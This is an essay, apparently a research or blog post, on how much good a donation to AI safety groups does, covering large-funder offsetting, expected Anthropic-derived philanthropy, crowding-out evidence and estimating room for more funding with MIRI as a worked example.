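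A gift that looks less valuable can therefore do more good, as long as the large funder won't offset it. GiveWell's marginal programs were then about seven or eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. A 45% discount reduces seven to about four, so a donor would do better to give to a program rated at five that Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund.

One reader pointed out that several years might pass between the arrival of AGI and when money stops being useful, and that a funder that foresaw this could spend much faster. The author added this to the model by assuming that, if the transition is slow, the funder spends its remaining money on less valuable projects. With about a 40% chance of a slow transition, the result rose by only about five percentage points.

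Applying the model to AI safety is an inference, and the result depends on when the funder spends the freed dollar. In the model, the funder spreads each freed dollar evenly over its remaining years. If it instead keeps to its planned yearly budgets, it will spend the extra dollar after all its other money, and the dollar will do nothing if AGI arrives before then. At the other extreme, a funder with a fixed AI budget for this year may give the freed dollar to another AI group within months, in which case no value is lost. Coefficient doesn't seem to fit either extreme. Its AI commitments for 2026 grew to several times what Berger had suggested in March, which shows that it isn't holding to a fixed budget, but also that it can bring spending forward.

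Coefficient's current spending rate is also hard to work out. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* implied that Moskovitz had about $10 billion. Coefficient's commitments this year to AI safety and to GiveWell's recommendations alone come to about $2 billion, or 20% of that, although some of the AI money is for later years and some comes from other donors. But Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and KQED reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit last year. If the stake is worth tens of billions of dollars, the true rate is far below 20%, and much more of their money could be unspent when it stops being useful.

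### Anthropic's stock market debut

The value of a freed dollar also depends on other people's wealth. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, which raised about $93.5 billion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that this price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion.

A large part of that wealth could go to charity. The values below use the $83 price.

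| Source | Approximate value | When it could be available |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity | $112B | They can't sell most shares for up to a year, but can sell some after about six months |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching shares | $66B | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $70B | The company has announced no timetable |

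The founders' figure is easy to check. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder holds about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, 80% of the seven founders' shares is worth about $112 billion. The employee figure is less certain because it adjusts a TechCrunch estimate, reported by Canelakes, to the lower share price. Much of the employee figure is the company's match of up to three shares for each one an employee pledges.

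In May, Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, predicted in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that AI wealth would add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give. According to The Next Web, the lower figure assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees give away 10% of their combined holdings of about $370 billion each year.

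At $37 billion a year, the new giving would be 20 times this year's philanthropic funding for AI safety. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field's philanthropic funding would double.

The 10% rate may be much too high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one participant noted that even wealthy people have tended to give only about 1% or 1.5% a year, including during earlier waves of new wealth. At 1.5%, the same $370 billion would produce about $5.6 billion a year. A 5% share of that, $280 million, would increase AI safety funding by 15%.

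Money that employees put into donor-advised funds could reach charities faster. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts pay out an average of about a quarter of their assets each year. But no rule requires them to pay out anything, and a donor who has already taken the tax deduction can wait for decades.

### The case for giving early

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) argued that people who share the outlook of many Anthropic employees should give before those employees can. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone has $200,000 to donate. They could give half now and half next year, or all of it now. The second $100,000 would add about 9% to the charity's income if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

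Kaufman usually gives half his income and was considering giving some of his savings too. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy started funding it.

The size of the advantage depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the budget grows. Todd thought that returns on AI alignment work, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, were probably close to logarithmic, meaning each doubling of spending adds about the same amount of good. A dollar then does about half as much good when the budget is twice as large. If that holds for Kaufman's charity, the $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as next.

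The same assumption allows a rough test of Kaufman's advice. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has roughly tripled since 2025, so if the field were one large charity with logarithmic returns, a dollar given in December 2025 would have done about three times as much good as one given in 2026. His advice seems to have been right, at least for groups that shared in the growth.

A donor in December 2026 may not have the same opportunity. If new wealth doubles the field's funding, a dollar given beforehand does twice as much as one given afterwards. If the wealthy give at their historical rate and funding grows by only 15%, the early dollar does 15% more. The advantage is smaller still when unmet needs carry over to the next year, because later donors can fund some of them.

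Large funders can also anticipate the money. AI safety funding increased in 2026, before most Anthropic employees could sell their shares, and Coefficient supplied almost half of the increase. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate their giving" and said it was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. If large funders spend more now because they expect others to spend more later, they fill some of the funding gaps that made early gifts so valuable.

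Coefficient followed this reasoning openly when it increased its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. Its models suggested that donors do the most good in global health when total funding is fairly even from year to year, so that each year's best opportunities get funded. A funder that expects much more money to arrive later should therefore spend its own sooner. Coefficient also wanted charities to hire staff and expand into new regions so they could use larger donations later. A secondary reason was that transformative AI might make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid. Good Ventures has also long preferred to spend faster, which was the final reason.

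The $825 million was a one-off increase, and GiveWell had to find uses for it quickly. GiveWell had granted $418 million in 2025 and expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion (GiveWell, 2026). Coefficient acknowledged that an extra dollar given through GiveWell would do less good than in the previous couple of years, but still thought donors should give now rather than wait a year, because their money would help build capacity.

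### Building organizations before the money comes

The case for building capacity may be stronger in AI safety, where fewer organizations can absorb large sums. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, cited Coefficient's GiveWell decision and called for a similar increase for AI. Someone who wants to start an organization must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. Whether a pilot goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many institutional funders don't make grants that small. The Transformative AI Fund usually gives less than $150,000 at a time. It started with about $1 million and says it could use several times more.

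EA Funds was trying to raise money with this argument, but the reasoning is plausible. If a new group takes two years to hire a team and show results, a billionaire who arrives in 2028 can't make up that time. This argument depends more than Kaufman's on the expected money arriving. His donor gives early because later dollars will be worth less. If the later dollars never come, the early gift has still helped, and the donor has lost little by giving it sooner. A new organization, however, needs other people to keep funding it after the first gift. If they don't, its staff may lose their jobs after a year or two, as happened to some people when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and its founder's grants disappeared.

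EA Funds also points out that people will keep starting small projects after the new money arrives. First grants will therefore still be needed, which weakens the claim that donors have to make them now. A donor who misses this year's new groups can support next year's, as long as there is still time for the work to matter.

### Will the money arrive, and will it go to AI safety?

The founders' pledges are the largest of Anthropic's three sources of money and the least certain. The company describes them in its stock market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, partly because they are busy, but he expected the founders to follow through eventually. If they don't give until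 2040, their pledges should barely affect someone's decision about whether to give this year.

The pledges' value also changes with the share price. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, the pledges were worth about $38 billion. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the debut and closed at $106.45 on November 30. The founders' pledges would have been worth about $99 billion at the low and $143 billion at the close. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that the price could fall over the next year as insiders become free to sell billions of shares. Many donors would then be selling at the same time, probably at lower prices.

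Coefficient's own giving may depend on the same assets. In July it wrote that much of the money it expected relied on "some extremely volatile assets", and that it was quite possible the money wouldn't materialize. It did not name the assets, but the obvious candidates are stakes in AI companies. A fall in AI shares could reduce giving by both the new donors and Good Ventures, just when the groups they had encouraged to grow needed more money.

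The new donors may also prefer other causes. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its Public Benefit Fund, and that the company expects to keep much of its AI safety research in-house. At least one founder plans to give to a US savings program for children. Others may choose global health, which has room for very large sums. A post in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* series argued that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. This room for more funding also sets a minimum value for a freed dollar, because Good Ventures can move money to global health if it runs out of good AI grants. That minimum matters little to a donor who cares only about AI.

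Some AI safety groups won't accept money from the AI industry. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes none from AI companies or their executives. Donors with no ties to the industry may be as useful to such a group in 2028 as they are now.

This uncertainty is a reason to keep some money back. Suppose returns are logarithmic and a donor thinks the field's funding is equally likely to double or halve next year. A dollar saved until then will do half as much good as a dollar given today if funding doubles, and twice as much if it halves. On average, it will do 1.25 times as much good, so waiting is better. Giving now is better only if the donor thinks doubling is more than twice as likely as halving. Many people who expect the new fortunes to arrive would think so, but they should account for the risk that the money comes late or goes elsewhere.

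The calculation leaves out work that can't wait. If AGI arrives before the bad year a donor is saving for, the savings are worth no more than a large funder's unspent money.

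## Do grants and donations attract or displace other giving?

A donation can affect other donors as well as large funders. Other donors may give the group less because it now needs less, or more because they trust whoever gave first. The group itself may stop asking for money. Economists call it crowding out when one source's giving causes others to give less to the same recipient, and crowding in when it causes them to give more. Most of their evidence comes from government grants to ordinary charities, such as food banks and housing groups. None of the studies below looked at AI safety, so applying their findings to it is an inference.

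### Why outside money could displace donations

Suppose a donor cares only about how much money they keep and how much a charity receives in total. They give it $100 a year. The government then raises their taxes by $100 and passes the money to the charity. If the donor stops giving, they keep as much as before and the charity receives the same total. They chose that combination before, so they choose it again, and the grant displaces the whole donation. Peter Warr, and later Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, derived this result in the 1980s.

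A foundation's grant doesn't raise anyone's taxes, so it displaces slightly less giving than a government grant does. To a donor, a $1,000 grant is like $1,000 of extra income that has already gone to the charity. If they would give the charity 2% of any extra income, they want it to have $20 more in total than before the grant, so they cut their own gift by $980, or stop giving if they were giving less than that.

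This theory implies that someone who gives a research group $500 should stop as soon as anyone else gives it another $510 or so, yet people keep donating to charities with budgets of millions. To explain this, James Andreoni proposed that people also enjoy giving for its own sake, which he called a "warm glow". Donors don't get that enjoyment from other people's gifts, so each dollar others give displaces less than a dollar of their own.

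Many AI safety donors probably fit the original theory better than most people do, because someone who tries to estimate the counterfactual value of a gift is trying to care only about results. But the theory also assumes that donors spend on themselves whatever they don't give, and these donors are more likely to give it to their second choice. That group would then gain what the first one lost. Studies that track only the charity that received a grant can't detect this.

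Donors may also take time to react. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), the economist Ali considered what would happen if Good Ventures filled whatever funding gaps individual donors left. He thought this might not become a problem for a couple of years, but that people would eventually realize their donations didn't matter. Participants in laboratory experiments also learn gradually, so a study that follows donors for only a year could miss much of the effect.

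### Charities that stop asking

Crowding out is hard to measure because the same events can affect both grants and donations. After a hurricane, both the government and the public give more to relief charities, which makes it look as if grants attract donations. In 1998 Abigail Payne used changes in a state's total payments to individuals to predict grants to charities there, since those changes have little to do with any one charity's popularity. This raised her estimate of crowding out from about zero to about 50 cents of lost donations per dollar of grants.

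Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used a similar method on the tax returns of 8,062 US charities from 1985 to 2002. They estimated that a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations by $727. They also separated the response of donors from the response of the charities:

| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change for the charity |
|---|---|
| The grant itself | +$1,000 |
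| Donors respond directly to the grant | +$45 |
| Donations lost because the charity does less fundraising | −$772 |
| Money saved on fundraising | +$137 |
| **Net gain** | **+$410** |

By this estimate, donors gave less because fewer people asked them, not because the government had paid. The split is less certain than it looks in the table. It depended on which kinds of charity were in the sample, and in some versions donors' direct response accounted for up to 30% of the crowding out. Andreoni and Payne excluded charities that never reported fundraising costs and those that reported them in only one year, and dropping the second group changed the results dramatically. The finding therefore applies to charities that regularly spend money on fundraising.

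In *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his work, Andreoni gives two reasons why a charity might cut fundraising that brings in more than $5 for every dollar spent. Many charities set a target for the year and stop when they reach it, even if another appeal would pay for itself. Watchdogs also rate charities partly on how little they spend on fundraising, which discourages them from raising as much as they could.

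Canadian tax data show more clearly who gives less when a charity receives a government grant. Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* covers more than 6,000 charities for up to 15 years. Grants left individuals' direct giving largely unchanged, but charities received less from special fundraising events and from other charities and foundations. Professional funders may cut back more than individuals because they know more about a charity's finances and have less need to rely on someone else's grant as evidence that the charity is good.

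### Winners and losers of the UK lottery grants

The UK's National Lottery gives part of its income to charities, and its records include applicants it rejected. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) followed 5,071 applications decided between 2002 and early 2006, about 61% of which succeeded. The median grant was about £139,000. If grants only replaced other income, the winners' incomes should have ended up no higher than those of similar charities that were rejected.

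They ended up just over 20% higher on average. The result held in a comparison of only those charities whose scores were close enough that a committee could have decided either way. For charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each pound of grant raised total income by about £1 over five years, so on average the grant displaced no other income. The margin of error, about £0.71 to £1.30, allows for some crowding out, but far less than the 73% in the US study.

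Charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million gained £1.64 for each pound granted, which would mean that grants attracted other money. But the figure fell to £1.11 when the comparison was limited to close decisions by the same committee, so the evidence for this is weak. The researchers found no clear effect among charities with incomes above £1 million, but the grants were so small compared with these charities' budgets that an effect would have been hard to detect.

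Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the UK results differ from the American ones because most of the UK grants paid for new projects. If a charity had not been raising money for a project, a grant could not displace donations to it. A grant towards the charity's usual running costs could more easily replace money it would have raised anyway. Charities that won grants were also somewhat more likely to survive, although the researchers did not consider that result conclusive.

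Other research is just as mixed. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers, found that about two-thirds of estimates showed crowding out. The results depended strongly on the research design, and laboratory experiments gave different results from data on real charities. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, compared four kinds of theory and concluded that none explained the variation in results well enough.

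One likely reason for the difference is that people in a laboratory know exactly how much others have contributed. Outside the laboratory, most donors don't know how much government money charities receive (Horne, Johnson and Van Slyke, 2005), so they can hardly respond to it. AI safety donors may be better informed than most donors, because Coefficient publishes many of its grants and people in the field discuss them. If so, the laboratory results could be a better guide to their behaviour than studies of the general public.

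### When a grant attracts donations

Donors may take a grant as a sign that a charity is good, especially if the funder has studied it more closely than they could. Kryvoruchko (2012), in *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?*, added this to the standard theory. In simplified notation, her result is:

*change in a donor's gift for each extra dollar of grant = (c − b) / (a + b)*

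Here *a* is how quickly giving becomes more painful as the donor gives more, *b* is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as the charity's income grows, and *c* is how much the grant raises the donor's opinion of the charity. If the grant doesn't change that opinion, *c* is zero and the donor gives less. If *c* is larger than *b*, the donor gives more.

In a draft paper covering 3,933 Canadian social welfare and community charities from 1997 to 2007, Khovrenkov estimated that one more dollar from a foundation brought in $2 more from private donors. The published version, *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?* (Khovrenkov, 2019), gives an estimate of $3. A simpler calculation in the draft, which did not correct for foundations choosing charities that were already becoming popular, gave $3.40 to $4.40. All the estimates suggest that foundation grants attract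 private giving, but they vary so much that it would be unwise to rely on any of the figures.

Foundation grants may also affect fundraising differently from government grants. In *Assessing the Role of Foundation Grants in Achieving Sustainable Fundraising by Canadian Charities*, a preliminary analysis of 19,061 charities, Khovrenkov (2023) found that a 3% increase in foundation grants was associated with a 1% increase in fundraising spending. But charities that put more effort into fundraising also tend to win more grants, so the grants may not have caused the increase.

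Better evidence comes from the large gifts that the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott made without inviting applications. In *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, Walsh (2025) compared 567 US nonprofits that received one of these gifts between 2020 and 2022 with nonprofits that had similar finances, matching four to each recipient. The average gift was $8.4 million, close to a year's revenue for the average recipient. Within two years, recipients had raised additional money equal to 64% of the average gift.

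For organizations that provide services directly, the figure was 91%, and nearly all of it came from private donors. For organizations that mainly make grants, it was 41%, and the extra donations disappeared by the second year, when government grants replaced them. Increased fundraising explained little of the overall gain. Walsh thinks the gifts acted mainly as a signal to other donors.

Scott's team chose organizations with stable finances and good track records, though, and some of their strengths wouldn't show up in a tax return. Other donors may have noticed those strengths independently of Scott's gifts. The matched nonprofits had grown at the same rate before the gifts, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

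Two other studies come closer to separating the effect of a funder's approval from that of its money. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (Karlan and List, 2012) found that a matching offer raised more when it named the Gates Foundation as the source than when the source was anonymous. The effect was strongest among people who had given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported. *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?* (Hungerman, Harrison and Li, 2026) studied charities that lost a foundation's $100 million funding competition. The foundation later gave some of these charities publicity, introductions and advice. The paper estimates that this help brought in over $40 million and greatly improved fundraising among the smaller charities.

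A large gift can also convince people that a project will go ahead. If a group needs $300,000 to open a laboratory and nobody has given anything yet, a $5,000 donation will probably achieve nothing, so each donor has a reason to wait. Once a foundation has promised $200,000, a donor can be more confident that the rest will follow. In capital campaigns, which raise money for large one-off projects, fundraisers often collect about 30% of the target from a few large donors before announcing the campaign. According to NBER, John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested this theory of seed money in a university's campaign in 2002, and their results confirmed it.

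Grants can attract and discourage giving at the same time. *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education* (Gannaway, Heutel and Price) examined every private donation to a large US public university from 1938 to 2012. Research grants from the National Science Foundation increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. Other federal research grants had no such effects.

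### Does a Coefficient grant attract or deter small donors?

Nobody appears to have measured how donations to AI safety groups change after a Coefficient grant, and individual donors disagree about how to respond to one. Todd treated Coefficient's grants as a guide for small donors, while Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before the grants began.

The effect probably depends on what the donor already knows. Someone new to the field can't easily judge a research group, so a grant from specialists could greatly raise their opinion of it. An experienced donor may already admire the group and learn from the grant only that it needs less money. The Gates experiment suggests that a funder's name matters most to people who have supported the same charities before. In AI safety, though, the people who most trust Coefficient's judgment are often those who worry most about funging, so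 they may believe the group is good and still give elsewhere.

Other professional funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, might cut back more than individuals do, as foundations did in Canada. Funders that take Coefficient's advice might instead give to the same groups as Coefficient. A small donor may then see their grants as independent approval, even though the grants rest on the same research.

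How much other giving a group loses after a large grant also depends on whether it keeps fundraising. Many AI safety groups have no professional fundraisers, so cutting back mostly saves the founders' time. If the founders use that time for research, the research may be worth more than some of the lost donations. Groups that limit how much of their budget can come from Good Ventures have a reason to keep asking other donors. Funders can also require groups to keep fundraising. Andreoni and Payne suggested making charities match part of a government grant with new private donations, which can work if charities are losing donations only because they have stopped asking.

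The same behaviour can cancel the effect of a small gift even when no large funder is involved. Suppose a group tries to raise $200,000 in December, always reaches its target and stops there. A $5,000 gift on the first day then displaces $5,000 from another small donor, who would have given at the end of the month but instead keeps the money or gives it to another group. If the group would have fallen short, or would spend anything above its target on useful work, the gift adds to its budget.

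### Can a small early gift help a group win a large grant?

A first gift could help a group survive long enough to produce something a large funder can assess. The UK evidence gives this some support, because grants had their clearest effects on small charities and showed signs of a larger benefit for those less than ten years old. But even the smaller UK charities typically received more than £100,000, often over twice their annual income. A $2,000 donation would change an AI safety group's finances much less, unless the group is one person who needs a few weeks' pay to finish a piece of work.

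Small gifts are also weak signals. In Andreoni's account, a leading donor can convince others that a project is good only by giving a large enough amount, since anyone can praise a project without giving much. Coefficient's staff would learn little from a stranger's $2,000. They might learn more from a respected researcher who gave the same amount and explained why. The competition study also suggests that publicity and introductions can be valuable without any money. A small donor with the right contacts may therefore help a new group more by introducing it to a grantmaker than by donating.

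Even a small increase in a group's chance of winning a large grant could be worth a lot. If a $10,000 gift raises the probability of a $500,000 grant by two percentage points, it brings in an average of $10,000 from the large funder, equivalent to a dollar-for-dollar match. If the group would have won the grant anyway, the gift brings in nothing extra.

It is hard to know whether those two percentage points are realistic. A group that received small gifts first and a large grant later may have attracted both because it was good. To find out whether the early money helped, someone would have to compare groups that received it with similar groups that narrowly missed out, as Andreoni and colleagues did with the lottery applicants. AI safety funders that score their applicants may already have the records needed for this.

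## How can a donor tell whether an organization needs more money?

A gift does little for a group that already has all the money it can use. Room for more funding is how much more an organization could use well in a given period, beyond the money it will get anyway. A donor can estimate it with a subtraction:

*room for more funding = planned budget − reserves above a prudent level − committed and expected income*

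The prudent level of reserves is what a group should still have in the bank at the end of the period, so that one late grant doesn't force it to lay off staff. Suppose a research group plans to spend $1 million next year. It has $400,000 and wants to end the year with $250,000, so it can spend $150,000 of its savings. A foundation has promised $300,000, and regular donors usually give about $50,000. The group still needs about $500,000.

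Of the figures used to estimate how much more money an organization needs, only the bank balance and the promised grant are known. The budget is a plan, the prudent level of reserves is a judgment, and the income from regular donors is a guess.

### Why the answer is a schedule

That $500,000 covers needs of very different value. The first $200,000 may prevent layoffs, and the rest may pay for computing power and a new hire. With another $1 million, the group could probably fund a speculative new team. A donor therefore needs to know what each further amount would buy.

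Some groups publish how much money they could use. Balsa Research, a small think tank that works on American shipping law rather than AI, did so in an appeal that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Giving Tuesday*. Balsa wrote that $250,000 would keep it running much as it is and pay for an editor, and that $650,000 was about as much as it could realistically use in 12 months. It estimated that a full-time analyst would cost about $150,000.

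AI safety groups differ in what more donations would pay for. Apart Research asked for $954,800 to employ eight people for a year and said it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, $500,000 would have lasted it six months. Forethought, which studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, was in less danger. It wrote in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it could already pay for its basic plans until mid-December 2026. Another $2.4 million would extend them to June 2027, and $1.5 million beyond that would pay for expansion.

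The most detailed public model comes from global health. In GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), the staff split each charity's needs into parts and ranked the parts instead of the charities. These are the parts for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets:

| Part of AMF's funding gap | Amount | Why GiveWell separated it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-relevant | $6.5M | AMF could enter a fifth country and learn whether it can work there |
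| Execution level 1 | $43.8M | With less than this, AMF would more likely than not have to slow its work |
| Execution level 2 | $24.0M | With this too, AMF would have about an 80% chance of avoiding a shortage |
| Execution level 3 | $24.0M | With this too, the chance would be about 95% |

The top two rows add up to $50.3 million. That is the $70.4 million of bed-net distributions AMF was negotiating, minus the $18.5 million it held and the $1.6 million it could expect from donors whom GiveWell had not influenced.

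The value of an extra dollar falls quickly from one level to the next. The last dollar of level 2 had about a 20% chance of paying for something AMF would otherwise have lacked the money to do that year. For the last dollar of level 3, the chance was 5%.

A large funder's grants can also change which charity a small donor should choose. GiveWell rated AMF and Deworm the World as equally strong, but it recommended that Good Ventures fill all of Deworm the World's needs except level 3. SCI still had an unfilled level 1 need, so GiveWell ranked Deworm the World third for individual donors, behind SCI, even though it considered SCI's program only about half as cost-effective.

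AI safety groups rarely have a list of contracts that need only money to go ahead, so any such percentages for them would be rougher. Even AMF was hard to predict. GiveWell stopped recommending it at the end of 2013 because AMF struggled to turn donations into agreements to distribute nets, and AMF signed no new agreements in 2015.

### A worked example: MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the race to build superhuman AI. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years and published most of the figures a donor needs. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and to start the year with $10 million without further donations. It wanted to start the year with two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million, so it was $6 million short.

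The formula gives the same answer. A group that starts 2026 with two years of spending will end it with one year's worth, so the prudent level for MIRI is $8 million. MIRI could then spend $2 million of its $10 million, which left $6 million of the year's $8 million in spending to raise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had promised up to $1.6 million if other donors gave as much, so MIRI asked those donors for the remaining $4.4 million.

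MIRI counted no other income in its forecast, but its *Financial Statements* show that its investments earned $1.8 million in 2025, which it could not rely on earning again. The audited accounts otherwise support the forecast. MIRI held about $11.5 million in cash and investments at the end of the year, including the December gifts that had arrived by then. It had spent $7.7 million, somewhat more than the $7.1 million it expected.

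The choice of reserve matters far more than these differences. MIRI (2017) had based an earlier fundraiser on an 18-month reserve, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), another research group, aims for 12 months. MIRI also said that it might spend $10 million or more in 2026. With $10 million in the bank, its funding gap would have been:

| Reserve wanted at the start of 2026 | Spending $8M a year | Spending $10M a year |
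|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None, with $2M to spare | None |
| 18 months | $2M | $5M |
| 24 months | $6M | $10M |

The $10 million in the last cell matches MIRI's "stretch" target. Two years is a cautious reserve, but AI safety groups have a particular reason for caution: a crash in the value of AI companies could hit most of a group's funders at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that large funders such as Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asked how likely AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher.

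MIRI needed money in December by its own two-year rule. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, which also secured the full $1.6 million from SFF and reduced the gap to $2.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to reach its target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon after.

Together with the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold, these gifts come to $26.3 million, enough for more than three years at $8 million a year. MIRI would have fallen short of a two-year reserve again only if it had planned to spend over $13 million a year. It published the news in June, so someone who gave in March because of the December appeal may have been covering a shortfall that no longer existed.

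The December gifts look less valuable in hindsight too. The anonymous donor wanted to complete the target and might have given $100,000 more if small donors had given $100,000 less. But MIRI said that the larger reserves would make it more confident about hiring. If it grows quickly, it will use the early gifts sooner than calculated above.

A donor who knows about a pending grant can better judge a gift by estimating its value with and without the grant, then weighting each estimate by its probability. If the grant has a 50% chance of arriving, and $10,000 would do 4 units of good with it and 10 without it, the gift is worth 7 units on average. Subtracting the grant's expected value from the funding gap can be misleading. Suppose a donor had known in December that MIRI had a 50% chance of receiving $10 million. Subtracting $5 million from its $6 million gap would leave $1 million, but MIRI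 would have needed either $6 million or nothing. Donors can often avoid the guess by waiting for the decision, although waiting past December 31 would have meant missing SFF's offer to MIRI.

By December 2026 the calculation has changed again. If MIRI spent $8 million in 2026 and received nothing else, it would have about $18 million left, still enough for more than two years. If it spent $10 million and planned to spend the same each year, it would be almost $4 million short of a two-year reserve.

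### Why gaps survive in a field with money

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient's money was sitting unspent for lack of grantmakers. The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could use an extra $10 million well, even by Coefficient's standards. He pointed out that SFF hires, for a month or two, people who know the field, sometimes including him, and that they move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

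Another reader noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser did not discuss them individually, but he gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient considers good may still be short of money:

- The group wants other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- Its extra work would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's funding bar.
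- Its need arose after Coefficient last funded it, and staff cannot investigate every grantee again every few months.
- It is in the queue for renewal or expansion, and nobody has had time to look at it.

For a small donor, the most promising of these is a group that wants funders besides Coefficient. Coefficient can't fill that gap however much money it has, so it has little reason to cut its grant when someone else gives. If its share is capped, it may even give more. Almost any charity would like more funders, though, so the donor should still check that the group has set a limit or turned money down.

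When the extra work a gift would fund falls below Coefficient's bar, the gift is also unlikely to displace a grant, but Coefficient's staff think the work is a worse use of money than their other options. The donor should give only if they disagree with that judgment or have nothing better to fund. Donors can easily miss this with a famous group, because Coefficient may already pay for its best projects. A general donation then funds whatever the group would otherwise have cut, so the donor should judge that work rather than the group's reputation. Coefficient may also lower its bar later and pay for the work itself.

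If the need is new, a small donor can give before a large funder notices it. Getting the money sooner matters a lot if the group wants to hire a good candidate who has another job offer, but very little if the group would only save the money. Coefficient may later give less because the group's funding gap is smaller, but the candidate will have started work months earlier.

A gift is most likely to be offset when the group is waiting for a decision from Coefficient, which may be about to pay for the same thing. Covering a month's salaries until the decision can still prevent a resignation, but paying for the whole of next year may mainly save Coefficient money. The donor needs to know when the decision is due and what the group will do if Coefficient says no.

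Muehlhauser added that Alexander might have heard about a funding gap that a newly approved grant had already closed. Anyone who relied on MIRI's December figures in March would have been misled in the same way.

His reply does not fully answer Alexander. Groups with new needs and groups in the queue lack money because Coefficient lacks staff, and Alexander was asking why it couldn't decide faster on groups it already knew. Muehlhauser answered that his team would probably spend most of its new staff time on strategy and finding founders for new organizations. That work takes much longer than choosing among applications, which as far as he knew was nearly all that SFF did. Coefficient may be right to prefer that work, but it leaves gaps at existing groups that other donors can fill.

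### The shortage of grantmakers

The best evidence that staff time limits spending comes from Coefficient's technical safety team, which tripled in size and went from $40 million in grants in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. By late November 2025 it still had only three people investigating grants. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, by a member of the team, reports that the good done per dollar stayed about the same as the team grew. If the best opportunities had been running out, the additional grants should have been worse on average.

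The team was judging its own grants, though, in a post that encouraged people to join it. Peter Favaloro, who worked on the same kind of grants when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had limited their grantmaking too much. But he wrote that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

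Both accounts can be true if good projects mostly appear after a grantmaker has spent months looking for a founder and improving a plan. Coefficient Giving has moved toward this approach. It closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free up staff, and it now invites founders to start ambitious new AI safety projects through *Project Tailwind*.

Other large funders also told 80,000 Hours that staff capacity limits how much they give, although 80,000 Hours itself gets most of its money from Coefficient. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time.

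Some of the money Coefficient committed in 2026 went to well-known groups in very large multi-year grants, which probably take much less staff time per dollar than small grants to new groups. Alexander had asked for roughly this. So a donor is now less likely to find an urgent funding gap at a famous laboratory than at a group no grantmaker has had time to study.

### Can a donor trust what a group says it needs?

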